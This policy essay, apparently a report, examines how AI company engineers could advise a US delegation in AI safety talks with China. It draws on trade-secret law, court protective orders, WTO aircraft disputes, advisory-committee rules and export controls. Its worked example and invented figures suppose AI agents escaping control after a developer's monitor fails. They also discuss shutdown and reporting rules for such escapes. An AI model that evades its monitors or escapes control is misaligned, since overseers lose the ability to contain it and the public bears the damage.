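OpenAI's main remedy would be the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a company sue over the disclosure or use of its secrets. OpenAI would need to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect the information and that the engineer knew of a duty to keep it secret. Its claim would be weaker if Chinese delegates had heard the same facts and had not promised OpenAI to keep them secret. The government could at least make the engineer's duty clear by having the engineer sign, before the session, a confidentiality agreement that OpenAI could enforce.

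Proving that Google had used the secret would be harder. If Google abandoned its monitor, its records might show that an engineer had doubts, but not where the doubts came from. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, and the engineer could have acted without it.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, would normally not apply to a Google engineer who attended as a private adviser. Prosecutors must first prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors. OpenAI's compute figure and monitor would probably qualify as protected information, since the act covers trade secrets, processes, operations and even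 a company's "style of work".

The act covers some company employees. The text in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* includes anyone from a private organisation who "is or was" assigned to an agency under chapter 37 of title 5. That chapter set up an exchange programme for information technology staff, which stopped taking new people in 2007. For ordinary officials, the act refers only to someone "being" an officer or employee, without the words "or was". A court could conclude that Congress meant to cover former exchange staff but not former officials. An engineer who had served as a special government employee might then be free of the act on the day they went back to Google.

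Another gap is that the act forbids people to publish, divulge, disclose or make known what they have learned, but does not mention using it. An engineer still in office who told a manager about OpenAI's monitor would probably break the law, but probably not if they silently used what they knew to avoid the same mistake. Separate ethics rules for officials would forbid that use.

The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, and the offender must lose their government job, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1905*. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal law enforcement, had counted two in fiscal year 2026 by August in its *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. That could mean officials seldom leak business secrets or seldom get caught.

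### Who may see a rival's secrets in court

Courts have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies that sue each other often need each other's secrets as evidence. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Access depends mainly on a person's job, because even an honest person can reveal something by accident.

Chief Judge Markey gave the leading statement of the test in *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984). American steelmakers were challenging a decision about imports by the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, and US Steel wanted its own lawyers to read foreign exporters' confidential information. The trial court praised the lawyers' record and accepted that they took no part in competitive decisions, but still refused them access. It thought employees were more likely than outside lawyers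 to disclose something by accident, and that these employees might later move to other jobs in the company. The material filled several volumes, and the court doubted that anyone could keep it mentally separate from what else they knew.

The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. Markey pointed out that some outside lawyers are very close to their clients and even sit on their boards, so a judge has to look at what each lawyer does. "Inadvertence, like the thief-in-the-night, is no respecter of its victims," he wrote. The decision did not give US Steel's lawyers access, but it stopped the trial court from refusing them just because they were employees.

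The opinion's lasting contribution is a footnote that defines "competitive decisionmaking" as advising on or taking part in a company's decisions, such as those on pricing or product design, made "in light of similar or corresponding information about a competitor". Anyone who does this can expect to be refused access, however trustworthy they are.

The Google engineer in the worked case would fail the test if they designed monitors for Google's agents. So would a manager who decided how much compute to buy for the next model. A Google lawyer who handled only lawsuits would probably pass. An engineer who investigated break-ins on Google's network might pass too, provided they did not advise the teams that build its models. Unfortunately, people who build monitors for a competitor are best able to judge OpenAI's failed monitor, and the test excludes them.

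In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the appeals court upheld an order that kept Symantec's secrets from Brown Bag's only in-house lawyer, who advised the company on contracts, marketing and employment. Even with good intentions, a lawyer who knew the secrets would have had to refuse to advise their own employer when the advice might reveal them. The U.S. Department of Justice cited the case in a lawsuit of its own, arguing that neither the defendants' business employees nor their in-house lawyers should see sensitive competitive information. Similarly, a Google engineer who kept their promise would have to stay quiet in the planning meeting while colleagues chose a monitor that the engineer knew was likely to fail.

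Other bodies apply the same test to more junior staff. GAO, which hears complaints from companies that lose federal contracts, lets paralegals and clerks see protected material only if they are not involved in competitive decision-making. The International Trade Commission's rules also take account of a person's likely future activities. That would matter for AI engineers, who change teams often and could go from investigating incidents to designing a product within months.

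### Penalties and breaches

The U.S. International Trade Commission has the most useful public record of how often protective orders are breached. It decides whether imports have injured American industries, and under these orders it shows companies' confidential data to the lawyers and consultants on each side. Since 1991 it has published regular summaries of the breaches it finds. The latest available is the *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024).

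People who want access must agree to use the data only for the case, keep it off shared drives that others can open, report any possible breach promptly, and return or destroy the data afterwards. A breach can lead to a ban of up to seven years on practising before the Commission. The ban can extend to the offender's partners and employer, so law firms have a reason to watch their staff. The Commission can also throw out a party's briefs, report a lawyer to a professional association or refer the case to a federal prosecutor.

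In practice, the punishments have been much milder. The Commission described four breaches in the investigations it completed in fiscal 2024. It judged all four accidental and sent private letters of reprimand or warning letters. In one case, lawyers filed a brief with confidential data in a footnote, then filed a corrected version from which readers could still recover the data electronically. An economic consultant showed a slide with confidential prices at two meetings before displaying it on a large screen at a public hearing.

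These summaries are good evidence that most people who sign such orders try to follow them, and that they make clerical errors. They reveal little about whether people pass on what they remember, because all four breaches involved documents, which leave traces that a private remark does not. In three of the four, someone from outside the offending firm noticed the mistake.

The penalties would also work poorly on engineers, because engineers at AI companies generally don't need a licence to work. Lawyers do, so the Commission can endanger their careers by sending a letter. The government could instead threaten to exclude Google from future delegations for several years, but it might hesitate to carry out the threat because it would lose Google's expertise.

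The Commission has found that people who never signed an order cannot have breached it, even if their firm gave them the data by mistake. A delegation should therefore collect signatures from assistants and interpreters as well as engineers.

### The Airbus and Boeing cases

Governments faced a closer version of this problem at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the United States and the European Union accused each other of illegally subsidising their aircraft makers, Boeing and Airbus. To show that a subsidy had made Boeing lose a sale, American lawyers needed evidence about prices and costs at both companies. People working for the US government would then see some of Airbus's most valuable secrets, and people working for the European side would see some of Boeing's.

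The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* reproduces the confidentiality rules that a panel of judges adopted in 2012 for a later stage of the Airbus case. The rules divided business information into two grades.

| | Business confidential | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Possible effect of disclosure | Harm | Exceptional harm |
| Example | Price movements for an aircraft model, as an index starting at 100 | The actual price offered to an airline |
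| Who could see it on each side | Approved officials and outside advisers | At most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers |
| Who could see it from other countries in the case | At most five people each | Nobody |
| Where the other side could read it | Specified secure offices | A locked room at the owner's diplomatic mission, or at the WTO |

The definition of an outside adviser was the main safeguard against secrets reaching rivals. Advisers could not be employees, officers or agents of a company that made large aircraft, one of its parts suppliers or a passenger airline. They also had to be bound by an enforceable professional code, or work for someone who was. Boeing's engineers therefore could not see Airbus's prices, even if the US government wanted them on its delegation. Boeing's outside lawyers could see the prices but had to keep them from Boeing.

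People reading highly sensitive material could not bring phones or other recording devices into the room, and a log recorded what they had read. They could leave with handwritten notes, as long as they used them only for the dispute. The rules relied more on restricting who could enter the room than on controlling what they took out, which is sensible because people can remember what they read even without notes.

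A similar definition for AI would exclude more people than it might seem to. Excluding suppliers would rule out engineers from Nvidia, which makes the chips, and from the cloud companies that rent them out. Excluding customers, as the ban on airline staff did, would rule out staff from almost every large software company, because almost all of them are customers of at least one AI developer. An academic who consulted for Anthropic two days a month would probably be excluded too.

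The two sides still accused each other of carelessness. The United States admitted that it had once mistakenly sent confidential material by ordinary email. The European Union made a more serious allegation about Chetan Sanghvi, an economist working for the United States. The US government put Sanghvi on the approved list on 15 May 2013, and Sanghvi's report, dated six days later, referred to two confidential European exhibits. Sanghvi had not visited the European reading room in that time. The United States replied that its advisers had given Sanghvi only the non-confidential parts before the approval. The panel accepted this explanation and took no action, though even with logs and approved lists it had to rely largely on the US government's word.

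The panel called its rules the strictest in the history of WTO disputes, but they did not reassure everyone. In September 2013 it asked the European Union for figures that the EU had blacked out of its evidence. The EU handed over some but refused to give certain costs and revenues for a new Airbus model. The panel let it withhold them but reserved the right to ask again. OpenAI might likewise refuse to let officials discuss its training compute in front of a Google engineer, no matter what confidentiality agreement the engineer had signed.

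The two grades of confidential information were still in use after that stage of the dispute. WTO's *United States*, a panel report on American tax incentives for aircraft, lists separate procedures for each. USTR's *First Written Submission of the United States* (2019) shows how a government can publish its argument with both kinds of information removed.

### When a government answers for its advisers

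WTO members did not always accept private lawyers on delegations. In 1996 a panel excluded Saint Lucia's private lawyers, partly because it worried about confidentiality. The following year the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, let Saint Lucia bring them to its own hearing. The Airbus rules later let each government choose its own delegation but required it to make sure that everyone on it kept the proceedings confidential.

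The Appellate Body had already applied the same principle to a suspected leak. In late 2000 it was hearing *Thailand – H-Beams*, a dispute between Poland and Thailand over Thai duties on steel beams. According to the appeal report reproduced in WTO (2011), a coalition of American companies sent the judges a brief that mentioned "Section III.C.5 of the Thailand Submission", a confidential document that the coalition should not have seen.

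Thailand noticed that the law firm Hogan & Hartson represented Poland in the case and that another of the firm's lawyers had worked for the coalition. Poland replied that only four of its officials had access to the documents, and the firm said none of its people had helped with the brief. Neither Poland nor the firm could explain the reference. Poland said there was no proof of wrongdoing but accepted the firm's offer to withdraw from the case.

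The judges found initial evidence that the coalition had seen Thailand's submission, and they returned the brief. They repeated a ruling from an earlier aircraft dispute between Brazil and Canada that governments are "fully responsible" for their officials, representatives, lawyers and consultants. But they imposed no penalty on Poland. When Thailand asked them to find out how the leak had happened and to deter others, they answered that they had done all their mandate allowed.

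The principle is clear, but the remedy is weak. If the United States and China adopted it for their dialogue, the US government could not excuse a leak of Chinese information by saying that the engineer worked for Google, so China could at least hold that government to account. OpenAI would gain much less, because the principle makes governments answer to each other and not to companies. Like Thailand, OpenAI might be able to show that a secret had leaked, but not who had leaked it.

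### Competition law and the oil companies

Companies with engineers on the same delegation might also use the talks to cooperate against their customers. Suppose engineers from Google and OpenAI share a taxi after a session and agree that neither company will release cheaper agents until the governments have settled the rules on incidents. An agreement between rivals to hold back a product can break antitrust law, even if the engineers think of it as caution.

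In their operations manual, the U.S. Department of Commerce and the Office of the United States Trade Representative warn industry advisers that membership does not exempt them from antitrust law. They add that membership creates no special risk either, because exchanging information raises the same problems as in ordinary business. Companies may generally lobby the government together, but that freedom does not cover private agreements they make while doing so.

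Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and planned to share supplies in a severe shortage. Only the oil companies knew where their tankers were and how much oil they had in storage. But if rival companies compared cargoes, stocks and customers, they would be doing much of what a cartel does.

Section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gives a company a defence in an antitrust case if it acted to develop or carry out an agreement under the section and followed the section's rules. The attorney general must approve such an agreement, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, before the companies carry it out. Because this is a defence and not an exemption, the company normally has to prove that it qualifies. However, anyone who alleges that the company acted in order to injure competition has to prove it.

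The defence is tolerable because of the rules on meetings. The Energy Department gives public notice before the companies on the agency's Industry Advisory Board meet. The meetings are usually closed to the public, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can send monitors, and congressional committees can send representatives. The companies must keep a full record of each meeting, with a word-for-word transcript where practicable, and must record what they say to each other about the agreement outside meetings. The records go to the Energy Department, and the two competition agencies can inspect them.

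This arrangement works well for detecting agreements between companies. If two companies divided up customers during a meeting, the transcript would show it. The arrangement is much less useful against the kind of leak in the worked case. A transcript could prove that an employee of one oil company had heard about another's stocks, but not that the employee remembered them when bidding for a cargo the following week.

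For AI, this arrangement would suit preparatory meetings in Washington better than sessions with China. Engineers from several companies could discuss what counts as a serious incident while a Justice Department lawyer listened. In a session in Shenzhen, the lawyer would take one of the delegation's seats, and the Chinese government might object to a full transcript. Congress might not need to write a new law from scratch. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a similar defence for voluntary agreements that serve national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure, and the government used it for medical supplies in 2020. A 2015 law also let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules, although Congress has since let it lapse at least once.

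### Four safeguards for the worked case

The simplest safeguard would be for the Google engineer to attend only when the talks concerned Google. The engineer would leave before the delegates discussed OpenAI, and so would not hear the compute figure or the explanation of the monitor. The WTO panel used a similar method. Speakers had to announce that they were about to mention protected information, and anyone without approval left the room.

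That would be harder with China in the room, because a Chinese delegate would have no reason to give a warning. During a general discussion of monitoring, a delegate might ask, "Was OpenAI checking each session separately?" The Google engineer could learn most of what mattered from the question alone. The head of the delegation could reduce the risk by putting company-specific items at the end of the agenda and sending rivals out before that part began. The main drawback is that no one from another company could then challenge OpenAI's account, so officials would need someone else who could.

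Another option is to keep the engineer in the room but make the information less precise. This can work for the compute figure, because China may only need to know whether the model is above an agreed size, and Google would learn very little from a "yes". An index like the one for aircraft prices would be riskier. If officials said that the new model had used three times as much compute as the last one, and outside researchers had already estimated the last one at 10²⁷ operations, Google could easily work out that the new one had used about 3 × 10²⁷.

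Blurring the details does not work for the failed monitor, because the useful lesson fits in one sentence. If officials said only that "a monitoring measure was insufficient", the Google engineer could not help them judge whether OpenAI had fixed it. There is also a good argument for telling Google about this flaw, since its own agents might escape in the same way. The government could ask OpenAI's permission to send every developer the same short warning, which would protect the public without favoring the one rival with an engineer present.

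A cooling-off period would let the engineer hear everything but would then keep them off related work at Google. Courts sometimes impose a similar limit in patent cases, barring people who have seen a rival's technical secrets from helping draft patent applications in the same field, often until a year or two after the case ends. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), an appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a new job at a competitor for about five months, because he could hardly have done the job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans.

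OpenAI could not count on getting such an order afterwards. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may not restrict someone's employment merely because of what they know. The government would need a contract signed before the session, like the one-year bar it could ask of a temporary official. A year might be long enough to protect the compute figure, which would matter little once OpenAI had released its next model, but the lesson about the monitor could be useful for longer.

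Google would also object, because it would lose a designer of monitors for months in return for a few days of talks. It would probably send someone less important instead. A cooling-off period is therefore most practical for engineers who already work on investigations rather than products. It is easy to check which team an engineer is on, but impossible to check what they tell a friend on another team.

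The fourth safeguard is to replace the Google engineer with an outside expert. In *U.S. Steel*, the dissenting judge, Philip Nichols, suggested that the court could appoint an expert acceptable to both sides. The expert would read the exporters' documents and tell the judge what they showed, without revealing the secrets. An expert from a federally funded research centre could do the same for a delegation, by reporting whether OpenAI's account of the monitor was plausible and whether its model was above the agreed size.

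This protects OpenAI best, but only if the expert is independent. Choosing someone who hoped to work at Google next year would only delay the problem, so the contract would need its own cooling-off period. The expert would also know less than a Google engineer about how such monitors fail in daily use. The expert could consult engineers at several companies before the session, asking broad questions, as trade advisers do, so that Google's engineers would struggle to guess which weakness had let OpenAI's agent through.

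## Whether an employer's interests distort the advice

The engineers whom such an expert consulted could keep every secret and still, without lying, give advice that suited their employers. Suppose US officials want to propose that each government tell the other when a company's AI agents escape control too often. To decide how often is too often, they ask an engineer from OpenAI and another from a start-up. The figures below are invented.

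| | OpenAI | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by agents in a month | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Escapes in a month | 50 | 4 |
| Escapes per million hours | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Over a limit of 10 escapes a month? | Yes | No |
| Over a limit of 0.1 escapes per million hours? | No | Yes |

The OpenAI engineer could recommend a limit on the rate of escapes, because the rate measures how safe the agents are. The start-up's engineer could recommend a limit on the total number of escapes, because 50 escapes can do more damage in China than 4. Both arguments are reasonable and both engineers may believe them, but each engineer's own company would meet the limit they recommend, while the other company would exceed it. If only one of them advises the delegation, officials may never hear the other argument.

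### Advisers who are openly partial

The US government usually accepts that some members of its advisory committees are biased and makes clear whom they represent. A representative member speaks for an outside interest, such as a company, an industry or a union. Conflict-of-interest law does not apply to representatives, so nobody has to check what shares they own. A special government employee, by contrast, gives the government their own best judgment and must disclose their finances. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also requires each committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, so that one member's bias can offset another's.

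Agencies have sometimes used the representative category for people who were not representing anyone. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined nine departments and agencies and found that three (Agriculture, Energy and Interior) appointed all or nearly all of their committee members as representatives. One Agriculture committee's charter called for impartial scientific advice on microbes in food, yet every member was a representative. Some members of such committees supposedly represented a field, such as toxicology. A toxicologist with shares in a food company could therefore have advised on food safety without anyone in the department knowing about the shares. GAO did not check whether any member actually had a conflict.

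Glynn (2004), then acting director of the Office of Government Ethics, told agency ethics officials in the memo *SGEs and Representatives on Federal Advisory* that expertise alone does not make someone a representative. Glynn was also concerned that some agencies might be using the label mainly to spare members from financial disclosure, which would be improper. The office clarified its guidance, but in 2008 GAO reported that some agencies might still be misusing the category.

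An AI engineer could fit either category, depending on what officials ask. If they ask what weekly incident reports would cost Anthropic, an Anthropic engineer can answer as the company's representative. If they ask how agents usually escape, they want an expert's judgment, and under Glynn's test the engineer should be a special government employee. A delegation would mostly need expert judgment. Calling the engineer a representative would be easier, since it avoids disclosure and recusal, but officials would then be relying on someone whose interests nobody had checked to provide impartial facts. The memo concerns advisory committees, and a delegation is a different sort of body, but the office's older guidance from 1982 draws the same line for consultants and advisers in general.

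### Whether other members correct the bias

Balanced membership can offset an employer's interests only if the other members want different things. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System, Gain Access to Trade-Pact Texts* (2023) counted 479 advisers on the trade committees, 401 of whom (84 percent) represented business. Of the 16 connected with the technology sector, 14 represented corporate interests, and none came from a union or a consumer or civil rights group. The project campaigns against corporate power and classified the advisers itself, but a few doubtful classifications could not explain such a large majority. The top committee was an exception, because the Biden administration had just given it a non-corporate majority for the first time in almost 50 years.

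Companies can disagree with each other, and a committee can overrepresent one side. Simmons (2014), in *Other-Than-Industry Representation on Industry Trade Advisory Committees*, cites a complaint from makers of generic drugs that they had one seat on the industry committees while brand-name drug makers had six. Generic makers want to copy a drug as early as possible, and brand-name makers want to delay them.

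Simmons suggests that industry's dominance affected the results. For example, the US trade agreement with Australia barred generic makers from relying on a brand-name company's safety data for five years. This is weak evidence, because American law already gave new drugs similar protection and Congress had told negotiators to seek standards like those in US law. So the trade office might have asked for the same clause even if generic makers had held all seven seats.

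Groups without seats have gone to court, with mixed results. In 1999 environmental organisations won a case about two wood and paper committees whose members all came from industry. The government argued that environmentalists already had a committee of their own. The judge rejected this argument because each committee had to be balanced in itself, its members saw information the public did not, and the environmental committee dealt with forest products only incidentally. The government had to try in good faith to appoint at least one environmental representative to each committee. It later settled a similar case about the chemicals committee.

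A public health group then sued for seats on trade committees and lost. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law gave judges no meaningful standard for deciding whether a trade committee was fairly balanced. An AI company in San Francisco that wanted a seat on such a committee would probably have to persuade officials or Congress rather than sue.

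Industry members have argued that outsiders would dilute the technical advice and turn the committees into debating clubs, and that other committees already give those outsiders a voice. That arrangement works only if each committee sees the others' advice in time. In 2009, members of the environmental committee learned that industry advisers had urged the government to challenge a European law on chemicals at the World Trade Organization. Some environmental groups supported the law. In testimony that Simmons cites, the head of one of these groups said the trade office at first resisted giving the environmental committee a copy of the recommendation, which delayed the committee's response.

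Having a seat does not always give a group influence either. In 2002 labour and environmental groups told GAO they felt marginalised, partly because they doubted their views got serious consideration. One hospital administrator among ten AI engineers might feel the same way in a discussion of how to count escaped agents.

### The ban on lobbyists

In 2010, the Obama administration tried to reduce special interests' influence by banning the appointment of registered lobbyists. But people generally had to register only if they made more than one lobbying contact for a client and spent at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. A company could therefore still send a vice president who lobbied for half a day each week.

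Six lobbyists sued over a ban that kept them off the industry trade committees. A lower court dismissed the case, but the D.C. Circuit revived it in *Autor v. Pritzker* (2014). The appeals court held that a committee seat was a valuable benefit even though it was unpaid, and that the lobbyists had plausibly claimed the government was making them limit their constitutional right to petition in order to get a seat. It told the lower court to weigh that burden against the government's interest in choosing its advisers. It also suggested asking how the ban protected ordinary Americans when the committees consisted of representatives of "the likes of Boeing and General Electric".

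No court answered that question, because the government changed the policy before the lower court ruled (Justia, *Autor v. Pritzker*, 2016). The Office of Management and Budget's *Revised Guidance on Appointment of Lobbyists to Federal Advisory Committees* (2014) limited the ban on lobbyists to those serving in an individual capacity, giving their own judgment on the government's behalf. It applied the same rule to delegations to international bodies and allowed no waivers, though lobbyists could still appear as witnesses.

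Knowledge Ecology International's *OMB's Revised Guidance on Appointment of Lobbyists to Federal Advisory Committees* called the exception for lobbyists who serve as representatives an enormous loophole, because lobbyists represent other people for a living. The distinction makes some sense, though. Officials who hear from OpenAI's lobbyist as OpenAI's representative know how to weigh the advice, and they would be misled if the same person served as a neutral expert. The bigger weakness is that the rule depends on a person's job, regardless of their stake in the outcome. An engineer with $4 million of OpenAI shares who had never lobbied anyone could serve as the neutral expert, unless conflict-of-interest law prevented it.

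### Whether a seat brings better terms

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much a committee seat improves the terms a company gets. The closest study, Park and Stone's *Firms Lobbying for Preferential Trade*, measures how hard companies lobby. It starts with 1,352 companies that appeared in the Fortune Global 500 between 1992 and 2018 and examines what they did when the United States negotiated 24 trade agreements. Thirty-nine of the companies had an executive on the top trade committee at some point.

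Park and Stone compared how lobbying changed among companies with a seat and among similar companies without one. They matched companies by their situation over the previous four years and gave more weight to those with similar size and investment records. In the year after a negotiation began, companies with a seat increased their lobbying of the trade office by 0.79 reports more than the others did, which is large relative to the average of 0.23 reports per company per year. They found no clear increase in lobbying of Congress, which fits their explanation that a seat makes the trade office easier to influence.

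The study's evidence on drug companies makes a seat on the top committee look less important. Most of these companies had no seat, but they cared a great deal about patents and found other ways to gain access. In the year after talks began, American members of the drug makers' trade association increased their lobbying of the trade office by 1.96 reports more than other American companies did.

It is hard to tell whether lobbying changes a trade agreement because companies do not get committee seats at random. Suppose an agreement protects software and Microsoft had an executive on the committee. The executive may have won the protection, Microsoft may have sought the seat because it already expected to fight for the protection, or officials may have wanted the protection anyway. Comparing companies of similar size does not remove the problem, since two equally large companies can care very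 differently about software. Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2020), in *Globalization for Sale*, found that companies that lobby on trade agreements are larger and more involved in trade than others, and that virtually all of them support ratification. These companies would probably gain more from the agreements than others even if their lobbying had no effect.

Research on the White House comes a little closer to showing cause. *All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2017) used visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found that companies' shares did unusually well around the time their executives met senior officials. The companies also tended to win more government contracts afterwards. Cancelled visits had no significant effect on share prices, according to a Cato Institute summary of the same title, which suggests that the meetings themselves mattered. After Donald Trump won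 the 2016 election, companies with access to the Obama White House lost about 0.8 percent of their value compared with similar companies.

That loss may partly reflect investors' expectations about Trump's policies, and a meeting with the president is very different from a seat behind a negotiator. Still, investors appear to think access is worth money. A company with an engineer on the delegation to China might gain in the same way even if the engineer's advice were fair.

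### Whether it helps to disclose the conflict

The best-known experiment on this question suggests that letting everyone know who employs the engineer is not enough to protect against distorted advice. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students at Carnegie Mellon University estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine it closely, sent them a suggested value. Estimators always earned more for being accurate, but some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

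| What advisers were paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and their estimates were about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the estimates still ended up higher. On average, the estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

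The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found a similar pattern with house prices, and evidence that people consider biased advice less unethical when the adviser has disclosed the bias.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) concluded that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurts nor helps. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that disclosure did less harm when participants had practice and advisers had a reputation to protect. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce bias if the people who received the advice were able to punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those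 who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

An engineer on a delegation has more reason to be honest than a student who will never meet the estimator again, because officials could check some of the advice later and stop inviting an engineer who had misled them. But officials would find it harder to correct for bias than the estimators did, because they can't look up the right limit on escaped agents the way anyone can eventually count the coins in a jar. An official who knows that the engineer works for Google still doesn't know whether Google's preferred limit is slightly too high or ten times too high. Disclosure would help more if it led Google to send someone without shares or the official to get a second opinion.

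### Choosing among AI companies

A second opinion from another AI company would often be useful, because different rules suit different businesses.

| Possible rule | Who would like it | Who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Only models above a certain training compute count | Companies with smaller models | Companies that train the largest models |
| Developers must be able to shut down every copy within an hour | Companies that keep their models on servers they control | Companies that let anyone download their models |
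| Governments report escaped agents but not misuse by customers | Companies that mostly sell chatbots | Companies that mostly sell agents |
| Whoever rents out the computers must report | Developers without a cloud business | Google, Microsoft and Amazon |

The shutdown rule could do the most damage to a company left out of the discussion. Anthropic and OpenAI could try to comply with it for the models they run themselves, but Reflection, which develops open-weight models, has no way to switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. If the only engineers advising the delegation came from companies with closed models, they might propose the rule sincerely and regard open models as not their concern. Reflection might learn about the rule only after the US had promised China to follow it.

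A bad rule would also burden smaller companies more. If the start-up in the first example had to hire ten people at $350,000 each to investigate and report escapes, it would spend $3.5 million a year. That would be 7 percent of revenue for a company that earned $50 million, but a negligible expense for OpenAI.

If there are six relevant companies and two seats, any choice leaves out four companies. Rotating the seats would be fairer over several years, but the company whose turn it was might have the most to gain from that session's agenda. It would be better to consult all six in Washington beforehand, along with smaller developers and companies that publish their models. If the Treasury set up a standing group to give it collective advice, the balance requirement would probably apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that an agency that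 creates a committee at its own discretion must also submit a plan for balancing the membership. Officials could probably fill a delegation's seats without such a committee.

If the White House left Anthropic off a delegation for criticising it, the company could cite *Autor v. Pritzker* and argue that officials were punishing it for exercising a constitutional right. It might well lose, because the D.C. Circuit stressed that *Autor* concerned only committees that Congress had created, and judges are usually reluctant to interfere in the president's dealings with other governments.

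Even a perfect mix of AI companies would share a bias, because they all have reasons to want few reports and high limits. Their engineers might disagree about whether to count escapes or calculate a rate, but still agree that ten escapes a month are nothing to worry about. Someone who runs a hospital network might think one is too many. Officials would need to hear from people who would suffer the damage, and from testers who do not work for the industry.

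They could also check the advice with a table like the first one in this section. Before proposing a limit, a government tester would collect each company's figures in confidence and work out which companies would have to report under each version of the limit. If OpenAI's engineer recommended a limit of 60 escapes a month and OpenAI had 50, officials should ask why 40 would be wrong, though there might be a good answer. This check would not require the engineer to admit bias or the officials to guess how large it was.

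## What may be said to, and heard from, the other government

Officials can check an engineer's advice in Washington before anyone acts on it, but they have much less control once the engineer is talking to Chinese officials. A careless answer could violate American export law, and something the Chinese side says could become a secret that the engineer has to keep from their employer.

### When an answer counts as an export

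The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US controls on civilian technology, which apply to information as well as goods. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include both sending technology out of the country and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export".

Company staff can export controlled technology just by talking about it. Oral exchanges at home or abroad already counted as a release under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and they still do. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for researchers, gives briefings and site visits as examples. Foreign governments and their diplomatic missions count as foreign persons, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*. An engineer who described a controlled process to a Chinese official would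 therefore be exporting it to China, whether they met in Shenzhen or at the Treasury in Washington.

The rules cover only information that someone needs to develop, make or use a product. They exclude anything a company has published without restrictions, so an engineer may repeat what is in a paper on a public website. Whether unpublished information needs a licence depends on the subject and on who will hear it.

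### Which AI information is controlled

AI companies no longer need an export licence to share most of what they know about their own models with China. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule containing this control, and BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

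An account of how a monitor failed would usually fall into the least restricted category. The engineer might still need a licence if the listener worked for Chinese military intelligence or for an organisation on Commerce's list of restricted entities, so the delegation should find out whom it will be meeting. The rules can also change quickly. In June, Commerce placed controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifted them.

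Advanced chips, and the knowledge needed to design and make them, are still controlled. The November rule also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in data centres abroad. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the dialogue, so the delegation should be able to get good advice on where the limits are. However, Chinese delegates may be less open with a department that helped write the rule.

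Information about hacking is harder to classify and likely to come up. The United States controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences, but makes an exception for sharing details of a flaw or an incident with the people responsible for fixing it. An OpenAI engineer could probably tell the Chinese official in charge of repairing a hospital network which flaw an agent had used. Explaining how to build a tool that exploits such flaws would be much riskier.

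The State Department has separate rules for technical data about weapons. They define an export similarly (22 C.F.R. § 120.50), and the department's policy is to refuse licences for China. These rules matter because the engineers who already have clearances often got them through defence work.

### The unscripted answer

Different people control different parts of what an engineer knows.

| Information | Who can approve telling China |
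|---|---|
| Design of an advanced chip | Commerce Department |
| Technical data about weapons | State Department |
| Classified information | Normally the agency that classified it |
| A company's trade secrets | The company |
| The US negotiating position | The head of the delegation, within the president's instructions |

One approval does not replace another. Google could agree to reveal the design of its newest chip, for example, and still need an export licence. Export rules have an exception for some US government activities, but the delegation's lawyers should settle before the trip whether it covers a private adviser's answers.

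Suppose a Google agent has escaped and a Chinese delegate asks how quickly Google stopped it. Google's engineer answers, "The stop command reached 96 percent of the machines within a minute and the rest within forty." Export law allows this answer because nobody could use those figures to build or run a controlled product. The engineer may give the figures if Google and the head of the delegation have approved them.

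The delegate then asks why the last machines took so long. They used an advanced Google chip that is not yet on sale, and a fault in its circuits delayed the command. Without a licence, the engineer may not explain how the circuits are laid out or how Google is redesigning them, because that would help someone develop such a chip. It would be enough to say, "There was a hardware fault, and we are fixing it."

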